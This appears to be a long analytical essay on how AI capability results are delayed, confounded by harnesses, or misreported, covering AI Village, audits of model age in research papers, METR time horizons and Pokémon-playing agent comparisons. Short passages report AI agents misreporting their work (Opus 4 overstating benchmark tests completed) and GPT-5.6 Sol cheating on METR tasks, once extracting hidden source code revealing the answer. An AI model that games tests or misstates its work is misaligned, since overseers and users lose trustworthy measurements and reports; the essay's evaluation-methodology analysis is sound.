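AI Village describes its results as "existence proofs of agent behavior, not controlled measurements". They show that a behavior can occur, but not how often it does. The review gives several reasons for caution besides the single copy of each model and the influence of other agents. Results from the general-purpose harness may understate what a model could do with specialised tools, and much of the work involved clicking through graphical interfaces, which early 2025 models were especially bad at.

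The same review nevertheless reports that Claude agents "led on nearly every goal". That is a fair description of what happened, but weak evidence for a ranking of developers. Anthropic supplied seven of the 19 models that took part in 2025 and Google only two, so Claude agents had more chances to come first than Gemini agents did. (OpenAI had eight, so numbers can't explain its results.)

Other people's summaries of the Village can also leave out its conditions. A table in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists the human role as "setup-only", which does not fit well with the months when any viewer could advise the agents. Its cost estimate of about $50,000 a year is also well below the $10,000 a month that Binksmith reported in June 2026.

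Outsiders can check such claims against the logs, which contain more than a million turns of computer use, many more than AI Digest can examine itself. But AI Digest warns that agents misreport what they have done, and that the daily summaries, which a model writes without seeing inside the computer sessions, contain errors. In summer 2025, Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests. The summary on AI Digest's timeline repeats the figure as fact, but according to the review of 2025, Opus 4 had done only a fraction of them.

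## How late evaluations arrive: audits of papers and dates from public trackers

Write-ups of the AI Village come out after the runs they describe. Research papers take even longer, because researchers also have to design a study and usually get it through peer review. Three audits from 2026 measured how old the models in such papers are.

### Ten points behind the frontier

The largest audit, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), searched OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, for work on language models dated between January 2022 and April 2026. The search returned 112,303 records. A language model screened the titles and abstracts and kept the 18,574 papers that tested a named model on an applied task, such as diagnosing patients or writing code, and reported a numerical result.

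Gringras and Salahshoor then scored the models with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the research group Epoch AI's measure that combines many benchmark results into one number. GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150 on this scale. Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, so competing top models can be just two points apart.

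The frontier on a given day is the highest-scoring model that the public could use. For a paper that tested model $m$ on day $d$, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = \text{ECI}_{\text{frontier}}(d) - \text{ECI}(m)$$

If a paper tested several models, the gap is measured from the best one. Across the 12,668 papers with enough information, the median gap was 10.45 points. About one paper in six had no gap because it tested the best model available. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. On the Pokémon stream, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never got past three badges, while Opus 4.5 won all eight.

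The gap is also growing by about 4 points a year. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most common choice in papers published in early 2026.

These figures leave out the months a paper spends in review, because $d$ is the day of the test, not of publication. Gringras and Salahshoor also plot the average model in each month's papers against that month's frontier. This gap, which is the one that matters to someone reading a paper on the day it comes out, was 7.64 points in April 2023 and 22.46 in April 2026.

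The index is only a rough guide to usefulness. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees.

### What an assumed date does to the estimate

Only 18.4% of the papers with available full text include the test dates. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assume the tests took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that is later. This imputation (filling in missing values) has a large effect because the best models keep improving.

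Suppose a paper's model scores 140. The best available model scored 144 a year before publication, 150 six months before and 155 on the day itself. The gap is then 4, 10 or 15 points, depending on when the researchers ran the test. The real data behave in much the same way:

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 points |
| 180 days (the main estimate) | 10.45 points |
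| 365 days | 3.83 points |

For the 746 papers that state their test date and used a model with an index score, the median gap is 3.52 points. Some of the difference from the 10.45-point figure may come from which papers are included, so the lower figure is not necessarily more accurate. About 28% of the medical papers give a test date, compared with 5% of the coding papers, and researchers who record the date may also take more care over which model they test. Applying the 180-day rule to the same 746 papers would show how much of the difference comes from the rule.

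Gringras and Salahshoor also assume that papers naming only "ChatGPT" tested GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the papers from 2025, 810 have GPT-3.5 or an older model as their best model, but only 174 of them name it. Most of the rest say only "ChatGPT". Guessing the version from the date instead lowers the overall median to 9.01.

The median stayed positive and kept growing under every time lag that Gringras and Salahshoor tried. So the lag is real and growing, but its size is uncertain by a factor of about four.

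### Older models, weaker siblings and missing settings

A paper can be behind the frontier because the tested model is old. Gringras and Salahshoor call this temporal lag and define it as the time between the release of the tested model and the release of the best model available at the time of the test.

A paper can also lag because it tests a weaker model when the same company already offers a stronger one of about the same age. Testing GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available is an example of this tier lag. Evaluators can avoid it by paying for the stronger model rather than waiting for a new release.

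Tier lag is hard to measure. The median was 12.63 points in the 4,014 papers where a stronger sibling existed, but it had to be positive because it excluded papers without one. It also depends heavily on one release date. Two models count as siblings of the same age if they were released no more than 90 days apart, and 2,588 of the papers pair GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4, which the index's data place exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier. Using that date disqualifies the pair and lowers the median to 8.54 points.

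Papers also often omit the configuration, meaning the settings and tools the model had. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% said anywhere in the full text whether it was on. Only 5.6% of papers on models that can use tools said whether the model had any. About 1.2% reported every setting that applied. In the notation $B(M, H)$, a paper that omits the configuration gives the score and perhaps $M$, but very little of $H$. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, to fix this.

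All this matters more because an estimated 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general, rather than just the model tested.

### Medicine, where the best evidence is the oldest

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical research, covering January 2023 to June 2026. For 5,775 of them, they could calculate the time from the release of the newest model family named in the title or abstract to the paper's publication.

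The average rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about eighteen months) in the spring of 2026. Some increase was inevitable because a model that is no longer updated ages three months every quarter. If researchers had kept their 2023 mix of model families, the average would have reached 10.92 quarters. Their move to newer models offset only about 56% of the drift.

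The lag depends strongly on the type of study. The table's second column compares each type with other empirical studies, after adjusting for publication date.

| Type of study | Lag compared with other empirical studies | Share on a discontinued model family | Share that specified the version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | 4.62 quarters longer | 62.1% | 50.0% |
| Reviews | 3.51 quarters longer | 64.8% | 36.9% |
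| Comparisons of models | 1.12 quarters shorter | 24.9% | 83.4% |
| Preprints | 1.13 quarters shorter | 15.6% | 77.3% |

Without the adjustment, the median randomised trial covered a model released seven quarters before publication, compared with one quarter for the median preprint. Randomised trials are the strongest evidence on whether a tool helps patients, but half of them don't specify which version they tested.

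Bin Tareaf and colleagues argue that trials are late mostly for reasons other than their length. Among studies of model families that were still getting new releases, trials were only 0.02 quarters behind other studies. They conclude that the problem is which models researchers choose for trials, which would be easier to change than how long trials take.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. It rests on 22 trials, and a trial's length affects which group it falls into, because the developer can drop the whole model family while the trial is running. The measure also seems to date an active family by one of its recent releases, so a slow trial of the original GPT-4 could be counted as nearly current. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues instead dated every family by its earliest release, the lag grew about twice as fast. Trial length may well matter more than they allow.

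### Forty papers, about nine months

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, took a much smaller sample and published the details of every record. The sample has 40 studies that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, chosen to cover many tasks and types of publication. The newest model named in a study was typically 281 days old when the study appeared. The median age was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints.

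Iacono picked the studies by hand and no second person coded them independently, so these figures can't represent the whole field, but the individual cases are still informative. One study came out three days after acceptance, when its newest model was about 287 days old, so a faster publisher could hardly have helped. Preprints can be late too. The newest models in three that appeared on 15 July 2026 were between 455 and 722 days old.

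In 35 of the 40 studies, at least one tested model had a successor in the same family by publication. Only three had clearly rerun some of their tests on a successor.

### Why an old result can still be right

Gringras and Salahshoor write that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." Iacono separates the age of a model from the question of whether a particular claim still holds. In Iacono's example, if GPT-4o scored 68% on a test in September 2024, that remains true of GPT-4o at that date. The problem arises when somebody shortens the claim to "language models score 68%", in the present tense.

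A ranking of models, or a statement that AI can't do something, may be out of date after the next release, but a finding about how students come to trust a chatbot, or how a clinic fits one into its routine, could hold for years. A newer model may also do no better on the task in question, and the only way to find out is to run it on that task.

Gringras and Salahshoor found no sign that negative conclusions came from testing outdated models. The models in papers with negative conclusions were, if anything, 0.29 points closer to the frontier than those in papers with positive ones, a difference that chance can easily explain.

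### METR's dates

A tracker that keeps a standing set of tasks and publishes on its own website should report results much faster than a journal. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, is a good test of this because its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has a dated list of updates.

A time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can handle. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying people to do it. It then runs the agent on the tasks and fits a curve for the probability of success, which falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This is the time a human expert needs, and the agent is often several times faster.

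The table shows how long METR took to publish its first result for each of four models released in 2026. The release date for GPT-5.6 comes from Iacono.

| Model | Released | First METR result | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 20 February | 15 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 15 April | 55 days |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | None by 8 May | At least 22 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 26 June | 13 days before release |

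This delay is much shorter than nine months, but it varies. METR published its figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro when the model had been working in the AI Village for 37 days. In 2025, METR added Claude Sonnet 4.5 one day after release and Opus 4.5 after 25 days. It also warns that it may skip some models, so readers can't infer how good a model is from its absence from the chart.

### Where the weeks go

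According to METR, an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first have to get access to the model and sort out any oddities in how it is served. With an open-weight model, they also need a provider that runs it correctly and keeps no data, since many of the tasks are private. Then they try harnesses on a small set of practice tasks and fix failures that the model didn't cause.

The main test consists of about 1,000 runs, with six attempts at each task. In theory this takes a day, but the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair, and some runs have to start again. Afterwards, people and language models look for runs in which the agent cheated, and several reviewers decide how to score them. METR says it doesn't have the staff to do this for every release.

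Early access can remove the delay. METR (2026) was able to report on GPT-5.6 Sol before its release because OpenAI had provided the model in advance, but OpenAI had to approve the text. The measured time horizon also depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard harness, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR thinks that the prompts in the harness can affect how much a model cheats, so the rate may partly reflect the harness.

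Early test results can also be out of date by the time they are published. METR (2026) published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but the observations in it dated from 23 September, 47 days earlier. By then METR had finished a broader assessment of AI research at Anthropic, based on much more internal information, and it refers readers of the summary to that assessment for a fuller picture. In the assessment, METR calls the snapshot it had tested "Model 3 Early".

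When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, it did not rerun models from before 2023. To draw one trend line back to 2019, it joined the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to the new ones for later models. That is reasonable for a long trend, but the early part of the line has no anchor runs on the new tasks.

### Tests that have become too easy

A fast result is of limited use if the test can no longer tell strong models apart. METR's fastest post-release result in the table, for Opus 4.6, was also very imprecise. The estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. When an agent passes nearly every task, only a few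 long ones are left to show where its success rate falls to 50%, and people's times on those are more often guesses.

Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, that prediction felt much too conservative. In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

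Harder tasks take time to build. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026, nine months after the figure for Opus 4.6. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and judged none of them useful. This scoring takes up the time of the same small staff, so the new tasks may not speed up future results.

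On an Epoch AI podcast, the host said that most benchmarks now last only months before models do too well on them, and that new ones can cost millions of dollars. Tom Adamczewski described building MirrorCode, a benchmark in which an agent has to recreate an existing program without seeing its source code. Adamczewski meant it to be very hard, but models could do many of the early tasks before it was released. One person did most of the work, and more engineers would have sped it up.

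Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team there, was less worried. Burnham estimated that GPQA, a set of difficult science questions from late 2023, lasted about two years. Burnham suggested releasing a few hard tasks early, to see whether models can already do them, before spending six months on the rest. In Burnham's view, a benchmark is worth having even if models have mastered it by the day it comes out, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number.

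## Gemini against Claude at Pokémon: a comparison across harnesses

A comparison can be misleading even when it isn't late. On 18 April 2025, Logan Kilpatrick, the product lead for Google's AI Studio, posted that Gemini 2.5 Pro had just earned its fifth badge in Pokémon. In the post, reproduced in TechRadar's *Google Gemini and Claude are competing on Twitch*, he wrote that the next best model had only three, "though with a different agent harness". That model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Joel Zhang, a software engineer not affiliated with Google, had set up Gemini's stream, Gemini Plays Pokémon, after seeing Claude's.

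*Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* compared the two runs the next day. Gemini was nearly twice as far through the game after about 68,000 actions as Claude was after about 215,000, so Gemini seemed to be playing much more efficiently.

### Problems with the counts

The factor of three depends partly on when the counting stopped. If Claude's count stops at its last notable gain, at about 118,000 actions, Gemini's lead shrinks from a factor of 3.2 to 1.7.

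Gemini's action count was also too low, because the stream's timer and action counter were off for roughly the first 48 hours. Joel Zhang later corrected the timer but not the action count, since it wasn't clear how many actions were missing. The stream averaged about 155 actions an hour, so the gap is probably around 7,000 actions, too few to change the comparison.

The games also differed. Claude played Pokémon Red and Gemini played Blue, which is nearly identical except that a few Pokémon appear in only one of them. The graphics may be a larger difference. According to the stream's page, Gemini Plays Pokemon (2025), a patch redrew Gemini's game in the style of the next generation of Pokémon games. Both models had trouble reading the screen, so the patch could have helped or hurt Gemini.

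### Two harnesses, part by part

Gemini's harness had a counterpart to each main part of Claude's, including the written advice and the second copy of the model that criticised the first, but the counterparts worked differently. Some details of the Gemini harness in the table come from the stream's page as it stood in June 2025.

| | Claude's harness | Gemini's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Screenshot with coordinates and walkable tiles marked | Screenshot with a grid and more detailed text labels |
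| Map | No minimap | Text minimap that fills in as Gemini explores |
| Finding a route | Ordinary code walks to a chosen tile on the screen | A second copy of Gemini plans the route by reasoning, and can plan beyond the screen |
| Advice | "Critic Claude" steps in occasionally | "Guidance Gemini" reviews the last 100 actions every 25 turns and suggests what to do next |
| Special helpers | None listed | A "Boulder Puzzle Strategist" for Victory Road, added later in the first run |
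| Changes | Mostly before the stream began | Throughout the first run |

The labels and the minimap gave Gemini a significant advantage, according to the April post. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 has stronger evidence that the text mattered. As *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025) points out, Gemini played about as well without the screen image, so it was more or less playing a text game. Claude had fewer labels and no minimap, so it depended more on its vision, which was poor.

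Joel Zhang defends the minimap on the grounds that people build a mental map as they play, which language models can't yet do by themselves. This is a fair reason to provide a minimap, but Claude needed a map just as badly, and its harness didn't have one.

People who watched both streams closely disagreed about which model had better help with navigation. According to the April post, Claude arguably did, because its tool reliably walked to any valid tile on the screen. A commenter argued that Gemini did, because its pathfinder could cross half a map in one go if Gemini had already explored that part. Claude's tool could only reach visible tiles, the commenter said, so Claude still had to work out how to get around walls. The commenter added that a model that spends a long time in a maze forgets its plan before it gets out.

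It is also hard to say whether Gemini's pathfinder belongs to the model or to the harness, because the pathfinder was another call to Gemini, which the harness instructed to simulate a standard search algorithm in its reasoning.

Changes to the harness during the run are the biggest problem for the comparison. Joel Zhang added the pathfinder on 14 April, and it got Gemini through a maze in the Team Rocket Hideout. Gemini earned its fifth badge about four days later. Zhang also edited the prompt to discourage Gemini from planning routes between floors, because it had started to hallucinate them. Once he told it to talk to a certain character twice to get around a bug in the game. He also told it to stay on one floor of the Hideout and solve the maze there, but it left. In the notation $B(M, H)$, the five badges therefore can't be attributed to a single harness $H$.

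### A caveat without a number

On his stream's page, Joel Zhang asked viewers, "Please don't consider this a benchmark", because Gemini and Claude had different tools and received different information. He never claimed that the stream showed Gemini to be better. When someone on Reddit asked why Gemini had been so much more successful, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion."

One reader called the April post a straw man, arguing that nobody had said the test was rigorous and that the stream was obviously for fun. The reader said that getting this far with a fairly light harness was still a win for Gemini, and that it seemed unfair to insist on something like Claude's harness, which wasn't open source and had left Claude stuck.

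Kilpatrick's post included the caveat, and TechRadar repeated it along with a summary of the April post. But Kilpatrick's phrase "next best" also ranked the models, which only makes sense if the two badge counts measure the same thing. Readers can't tell from the caveat how much to discount the result, because the harness might have accounted for one badge of Gemini's lead or for all of it. PC Gamer's *Google AI happens to be really bad at playing Pokémon* describes how Google DeepMind later used the stream as a case study in its report on the Gemini 2.X models, so the run became part of the company's account of what its models can do.

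Whether the harness was "light" matters because any model could "beat Pokémon" with enough help from ordinary code. Software can even finish the game without a language model. Another commenter on the April post mentioned PokeBotBad, a scripted bot that finished Red in 1 hour and 48 minutes in 2017, faster than the human record at the time.

### Three models in nearly one harness

The obvious remedy is to run the models in the same harness. The hobbyist mentioned earlier tried this in spring 2025 with Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and describes the results in *Research Notes*. He or she started with the public version of Hershey's harness and added coordinates on the screenshot, colours for walkable and blocked tiles, labels that the model could pin to places, a record of recently visited tiles and a second model call for advice.

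No model was clearly the best. All three saw very badly, even with the coloured tiles. In the opening bedroom they typically headed for the bed or a plant, sure that it was the staircase, and often wandered around for 50 to 70 actions before they stumbled onto the real one. Other differences were easier to see:

- Gemini had somewhat better vision than Claude. It noticed Pokémon Centers and the red mats at exits more consistently.
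- Claude was better than the other two at dropping a mistaken belief.
- o3 had the most impressive moments, and was the only model that ever went straight to the stairs. But it could not let go of its own errors. It once took something else for a Pokémon Center for 800 actions, at a cost of about $100.

Oddly, o3 made mistakes partly because it was better than the other models at using what was in its context, including its own false statements.

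The hobbyist would not rank Claude above Gemini, but was not convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better in the same harness. Any real gap might be due to the tree in front of the fourth gym, which Claude had trouble distinguishing from ordinary trees. Gemini might have been able to distinguish it, but the hobbyist had not tested this.

This is useful evidence against taking the badge counts as a sign of a big difference in ability. But the trial covered only the start of the game, and the streams diverged after the third badge, so Gemini could still have been much better at the later parts.

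The harness was also not quite identical across models, because Gemini and o3 each needed the same facts in a different layout. Claude kept the original layout, with about seven separate pieces of text and a screenshot, on the assumption that Anthropic would know how to prompt its own model. o3 also spent more tokens on reasoning, so its context filled up faster and the harness summarised its history more often, which gave it a shorter memory under the same rule.

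"The same harness" can mean that every model receives exactly the same input, or the same information in a form it can use. Exactly the same input favours the model that the harness was built for, which in this case was Claude. That comparison may still be useful to a company that is about to put a new model into an existing product and doesn't plan to change anything else. The hobbyist's approach makes more sense for finding out which model plays better, but it requires judging when a model has had enough help. If someone spends two days on Gemini's prompt and an hour on Claude's, the comparison still isn't fair, even though they have adapted the harness to both models.

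The written advice may also suit one model and do little for another, even if all of them receive it. Claude made better use of the record of visited tiles in a forest maze once the prompt told it to do a "depth-first search", a standard programming method. The hobbyist had found this tip while watching Claude play.

### Gemini's later runs

Gemini finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, after more than 800 hours. Joel Zhang then started a second run with stricter rules. He would not intervene unless a flaw in the harness left Gemini truly stuck, in which case he would fix the flaw and restart the game. On 22 May he reset the run so that Gemini would start alongside the new Claude 4. Gemini finished in 406 hours, while Claude Opus 4 stayed at three badges.

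The new rules solved the problem of the changing harness, but the two models' harnesses still differed, since Claude had no minimap. The rules also don't explain why Gemini needed only 36,801 actions the second time, down from about 106,500. The second run used a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and a more developed harness, and nobody is known to have run the old version in the newer harness. Both results are labelled "Gemini 2.5 Pro", but they are about as far apart in actions as Gemini and Claude were in April.

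After that, Joel Zhang removed much of his hand-written help. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang et al., 2026) describes the later runs. For Yellow Legacy, a fan-made version of Pokémon Yellow, general tools replaced specialists such as the Pathfinder and the Boulder Puzzle Strategist. Gemini could define its own helpers, run code and edit a notepad. With this harness, it beat Yellow Legacy on hard mode in August 2025, defeating the Champion on its fourth attempt, and beat Pokémon Crystal in November.

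This harness contained less knowledge of Pokémon, but it let Gemini write and run a search algorithm, whereas the old Pathfinder had to imitate one by reasoning.

The new freedom also led to new kinds of failure. During the Yellow Legacy run, Gemini tried to fly to the Power Plant, which isn't an available destination in that game, and wrote a tool to select it from the menu. The harness ran such a tool only if the list of buttons included the word "tool". Gemini put "Down" there instead, which was a sensible guess, so the harness ignored the tool and pressed Down. Gemini continued as if the tool were working and sent the same request 842 times. The episode lasted about three and a half hours. A stricter harness would have returned an error on the first try, though a more careful model would also have detected that nothing was happening.

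### The Crystal race

In late 2025, Joel Zhang streamed a race between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro in Pokémon Crystal, which he wrote up in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. Because both models used his harness, this is a far better comparison than anything from April. Karten and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro reached the early milestones in about half as many turns and with about 60% fewer tokens.

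The gap grew later on. In a lighthouse with pits in the floor, both models had to fall through a pit to make progress. Gemini 3 Pro avoided the pits as dangerous until it ran out of safer ideas, then stepped into one. Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in a loop of bad assumptions and took 16,403 turns to obtain the Fog Badge. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, Gemini 3 Pro collected all 16 badges and beat the game's hidden final boss, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got four badges. The article gives Gemini 3 Pro's speed advantage as at least twofold and perhaps eightfold. The range is wide because Gemini 2.5 Pro never finished, so its total time has to be projected.

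There was only one run per model, and a single lighthouse contributed a lot to the gap. The race is still reasonable evidence that Gemini 3 Pro was the better player, because its advantage showed up early as well as late. But the harnesses were identical only at the start. Each model wrote its own helpers and tools as it played, and after a few thousand turns the two were using different software. That is fine for judging the whole model, since building tools is part of the job, but it means the race can't separate skill at Pokémon from skill at writing tools.

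### How far a minimal harness gets

*Continual Harness* also tests three Gemini 3 models in harnesses with much less built in. The models played Pokémon Emerald up to the third gym, a stretch the test divides into 31 milestones. The minimal harness supplied the screen, a text map of the area around the player, the buttons and a generic prompt. It had no saved notes, helpers or tools for finding routes. The self-refining harness started from the same point, but every so often the model reviewed its recent play and rewrote its instructions, helpers, code and notes.

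The table gives the share of milestones reached and the cost per run. Each run lasted up to 24 hours, and the figures are medians of at least three runs.

| Model | Minimal harness | Self-refining harness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98%, $215 | 100%, $130 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77%, $30 | 80%, $42, when it began with material from an earlier run |
| Gemini 3 Flash-Lite | 20%, $11 | 3–13%, at a similar or higher cost |

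Refining the harness cut Pro's cost by about 40% but could hardly have improved its score, which was already close to the maximum. Flash gained little. Flash-Lite did worse with the harness's added features because it wasn't capable enough to use them. Crossed designs can measure this kind of interaction between model and harness.

By 2026, a strong model no longer needed hand-built specialists for this part of the game. But the "minimal" harness still included a text map, taken from the game's memory, that marked walls, walkable tiles and people and extended slightly past the edge of the screen. In April 2025, this kind of information was one of the main reasons to doubt that Gemini had beaten Claude fairly.

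### One game, one clock: the PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues designed the PokéAgent Challenge to replace comparisons like the one in April 2025. In its speedrunning track, every agent plays Emerald up to the first gym leader, a stretch with 15 milestones. The agent receives the screen and some facts about its team, such as levels and health, but not its items or the state of any puzzle. The track ranks agents first by the share of milestones they reach, then by time among those that reach all 15, and finally by number of actions. Each time an agent sends button presses counts as one action, however many it sends.

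Unlike on the streams, the game keeps running while the model thinks, so the test also measures speed. This suits someone who wants an agent that can act in real time, but a slow, careful model scores worse than it would on a stream.

In the competition, which ran in the second half of 2025, teams built their own agents, so harnesses varied while the game and scoring stayed the same. Six of the 22 teams with valid entries completed the route. The organisers also released their own harness and ran five models in it, which allows a comparison of models in the same harness.

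| Player | Time to the first badge | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Top human speedrunner | 18 minutes | |
| Heatz, the winning team | 40 minutes | 1,608 actions |
| Average human | 1 hour 22 minutes | |
| anthonys, the fastest entry to rely on a language model for play | 1 hour 29 minutes | |
| Deepest, in fifth place | 2 hours 4 minutes | 649 actions, the fewest of any finisher |
| Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness | about 2 hours 24 minutes | Average |
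| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the organisers' harness | 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes | Fastest and slowest run |

Heatz used a language model to divide the route into subgoals and write a script for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate the scripts and improved the networks through trial and error. The networks acted much faster than a language model can, which explains Heatz's wide margin of victory. Deepest used Gemini 2.5 Flash and would have come first in a ranking by actions.

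The runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 all used the same model, harness, game and scoring, yet the slowest took more than three times as long as the fastest. The gap in actions that made Gemini look so efficient in April 2025 was about the same size. The two cases aren't directly comparable, but a threefold difference between single runs can occur without a better model or a better harness.

Gemini 3 Flash was quicker than the fastest of those runs, so luck is a much less likely explanation for its lead. That lead may depend on ranking the models by time, though, because Gemini 3 Pro needed fewer actions than Flash but more time. We also can't tell from one harness whether the models would finish in the same order in another.

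The organisers also varied the harness by connecting the game to three general-purpose coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. These agents lost track of where they were in the game over thousands of decisions, although the same underlying models succeeded in the organisers' harness. With no harness, models completed effectively 0% of the route.

That last figure is hard to reconcile with *Continual Harness*, which appeared two months later and reports that Gemini 3 Pro completed 98% of a longer stretch of the same game with a minimal harness. Newer models may explain part of the difference. The text map may explain much of the rest, because a model that can't see walls can't make progress without one. The two papers share a lead author and a set of milestones, but their results range from near zero to near complete, depending on what counts as no help. Running the same model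 with and without the text map would show how much the map contributes.

The challenge's other track, in which agents battle each other, provides a measure of the harness effect. An agent's score is its expected chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Gemma3-1B, a very small open model, scored 29% without a harness and 53% with one. Gemini 3 Flash, a leading model, scored 71% without a harness, so the harness closed more than half of the gap between the two models.

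The organisers' description of the rival harnesses is less reliable than their measurements. They describe the Claude and Gemini streams as simple loops with no explicit way for a model to evaluate its own decisions, and present self-reflection as a distinctive feature of their own system. But Critic Claude and Guidance Gemini were already providing this kind of evaluation in April 2025, before the competition opened. Neither stream's full code was public, so the organisers had to rely partly on outside observation.

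The PokéAgent Challenge does not fully solve the problem of units either, since one action can still contain any number of button presses. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) instead counts game frames, which are the same length in every harness. Opus 5 reached the first badge of Pokémon Blue in 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol in 283,474 and Grok 4.6 in 477,140, differences that a badge count would not have shown. The human record is about 40,435 frames.

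## Three results of 2026 that depend on what the harness supplied

By the middle of 2026, finishing a Pokémon game was no longer remarkable by itself, because Opus 4.7 had done it in May and Gemini models had done it several times. After that, wins drew attention when the model had needed little help or had seemed unlikely to win.

### Fable 5 and the vision-only harness

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced that the model had beaten Pokémon FireRed with a "minimal, vision-only harness". According to the caption of a time-lapse video, the model had only raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game's state. The harness for the earlier Claude stream had supplied all three.

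*I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, a blog post by qingze, lists what Anthropic left out: the code, a definition of "minimal", the step count, the cost, the number of attempts, and whether Fable 5's fallback system had passed any turns to another model. The number of attempts is probably the most serious omission, because one win in one attempt is much better evidence of reliability than one win in twenty.

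Developers use "vision-only" loosely, too. Of nine open-source Pokémon harnesses that qingze examined, only one shows the model nothing but screenshots. That harness has no memory system, so it stops at 100 turns. Some harnesses described as showing only the screen also put the character's coordinates in the prompt. In another, the screenshot never reaches the model.

So qingze wrote a harness of about 800 lines that follows the description. On each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the harness replaced the history with the model's own summary. The game was a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, the only copy qingze had. The only run took place in July 2026, with a cap of 2,000 turns.

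| Milestone | Turn | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| First Pokémon chosen and first battle won | 72 | $1.58 |
| Errand for Professor Oak completed | 278 | $7.24 |
| Trainers in Viridian Forest beaten | 679 | $21.85 |
| Arrival in Pewter City | 1,381 | $50.14 |
| First badge | 1,785 | $65.40 |
| End of the run, on Route 3 | 2,000 | $73.50 |

The run confirms that Fable 5 can navigate from screenshots, at least early in the game. According to qingze, finishing now depends on budget, not capability. There is good reason to doubt this, because on the Claude stream Opus 4.6 got through most of Pokémon Red quickly and then spent months in the last cave. A first badge is therefore weak evidence about the later obstacles. A better reason to believe Anthropic is that GPT-5.6 Sol has also beaten FireRed with a vision-only harness, on a public stream, as OpenAI reported in July 2026.

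Without a step count from Anthropic, the cost of a full game is hard to estimate. The 2,000 turns advanced the in-game clock by about 19 minutes, and a human needs about 25 hours for the whole game. From this, qingze projects tens of thousands of turns and a cost in the low thousands of dollars, but the ratio actually gives about 158,000 turns and $5,800. At the pace of the first badge, all eight would take only about 14,000 turns and $520. A forum commenter reported that Anthropic's run took 50 hours, which would be about 15,000 turns at the speed of qingze's session. These estimates differ by a factor of ten.

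The in-game clock also gives reason to doubt the claim that the replication ran in real time, without pausing while the model was thinking. The clock moved 19 minutes during a session of 6 hours and 45 minutes, so it must have stood still for most of that time. According to the system prompt, too, the game advances only when the model acts. A pause matters little in Pokémon, where the opponent waits for your move anyway, but real-time play was one of the ways in which qingze's conditions were meant to be harsher than Anthropic's.

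Turn counts from this harness also have the usual problem that the number of button presses per call can vary between models. Fable 5 pressed 3.3 buttons per call on average, while Opus 4.8 never pressed more than three in earlier informal runs, although both received the same description of the tool.

### What Fable 5 already knew

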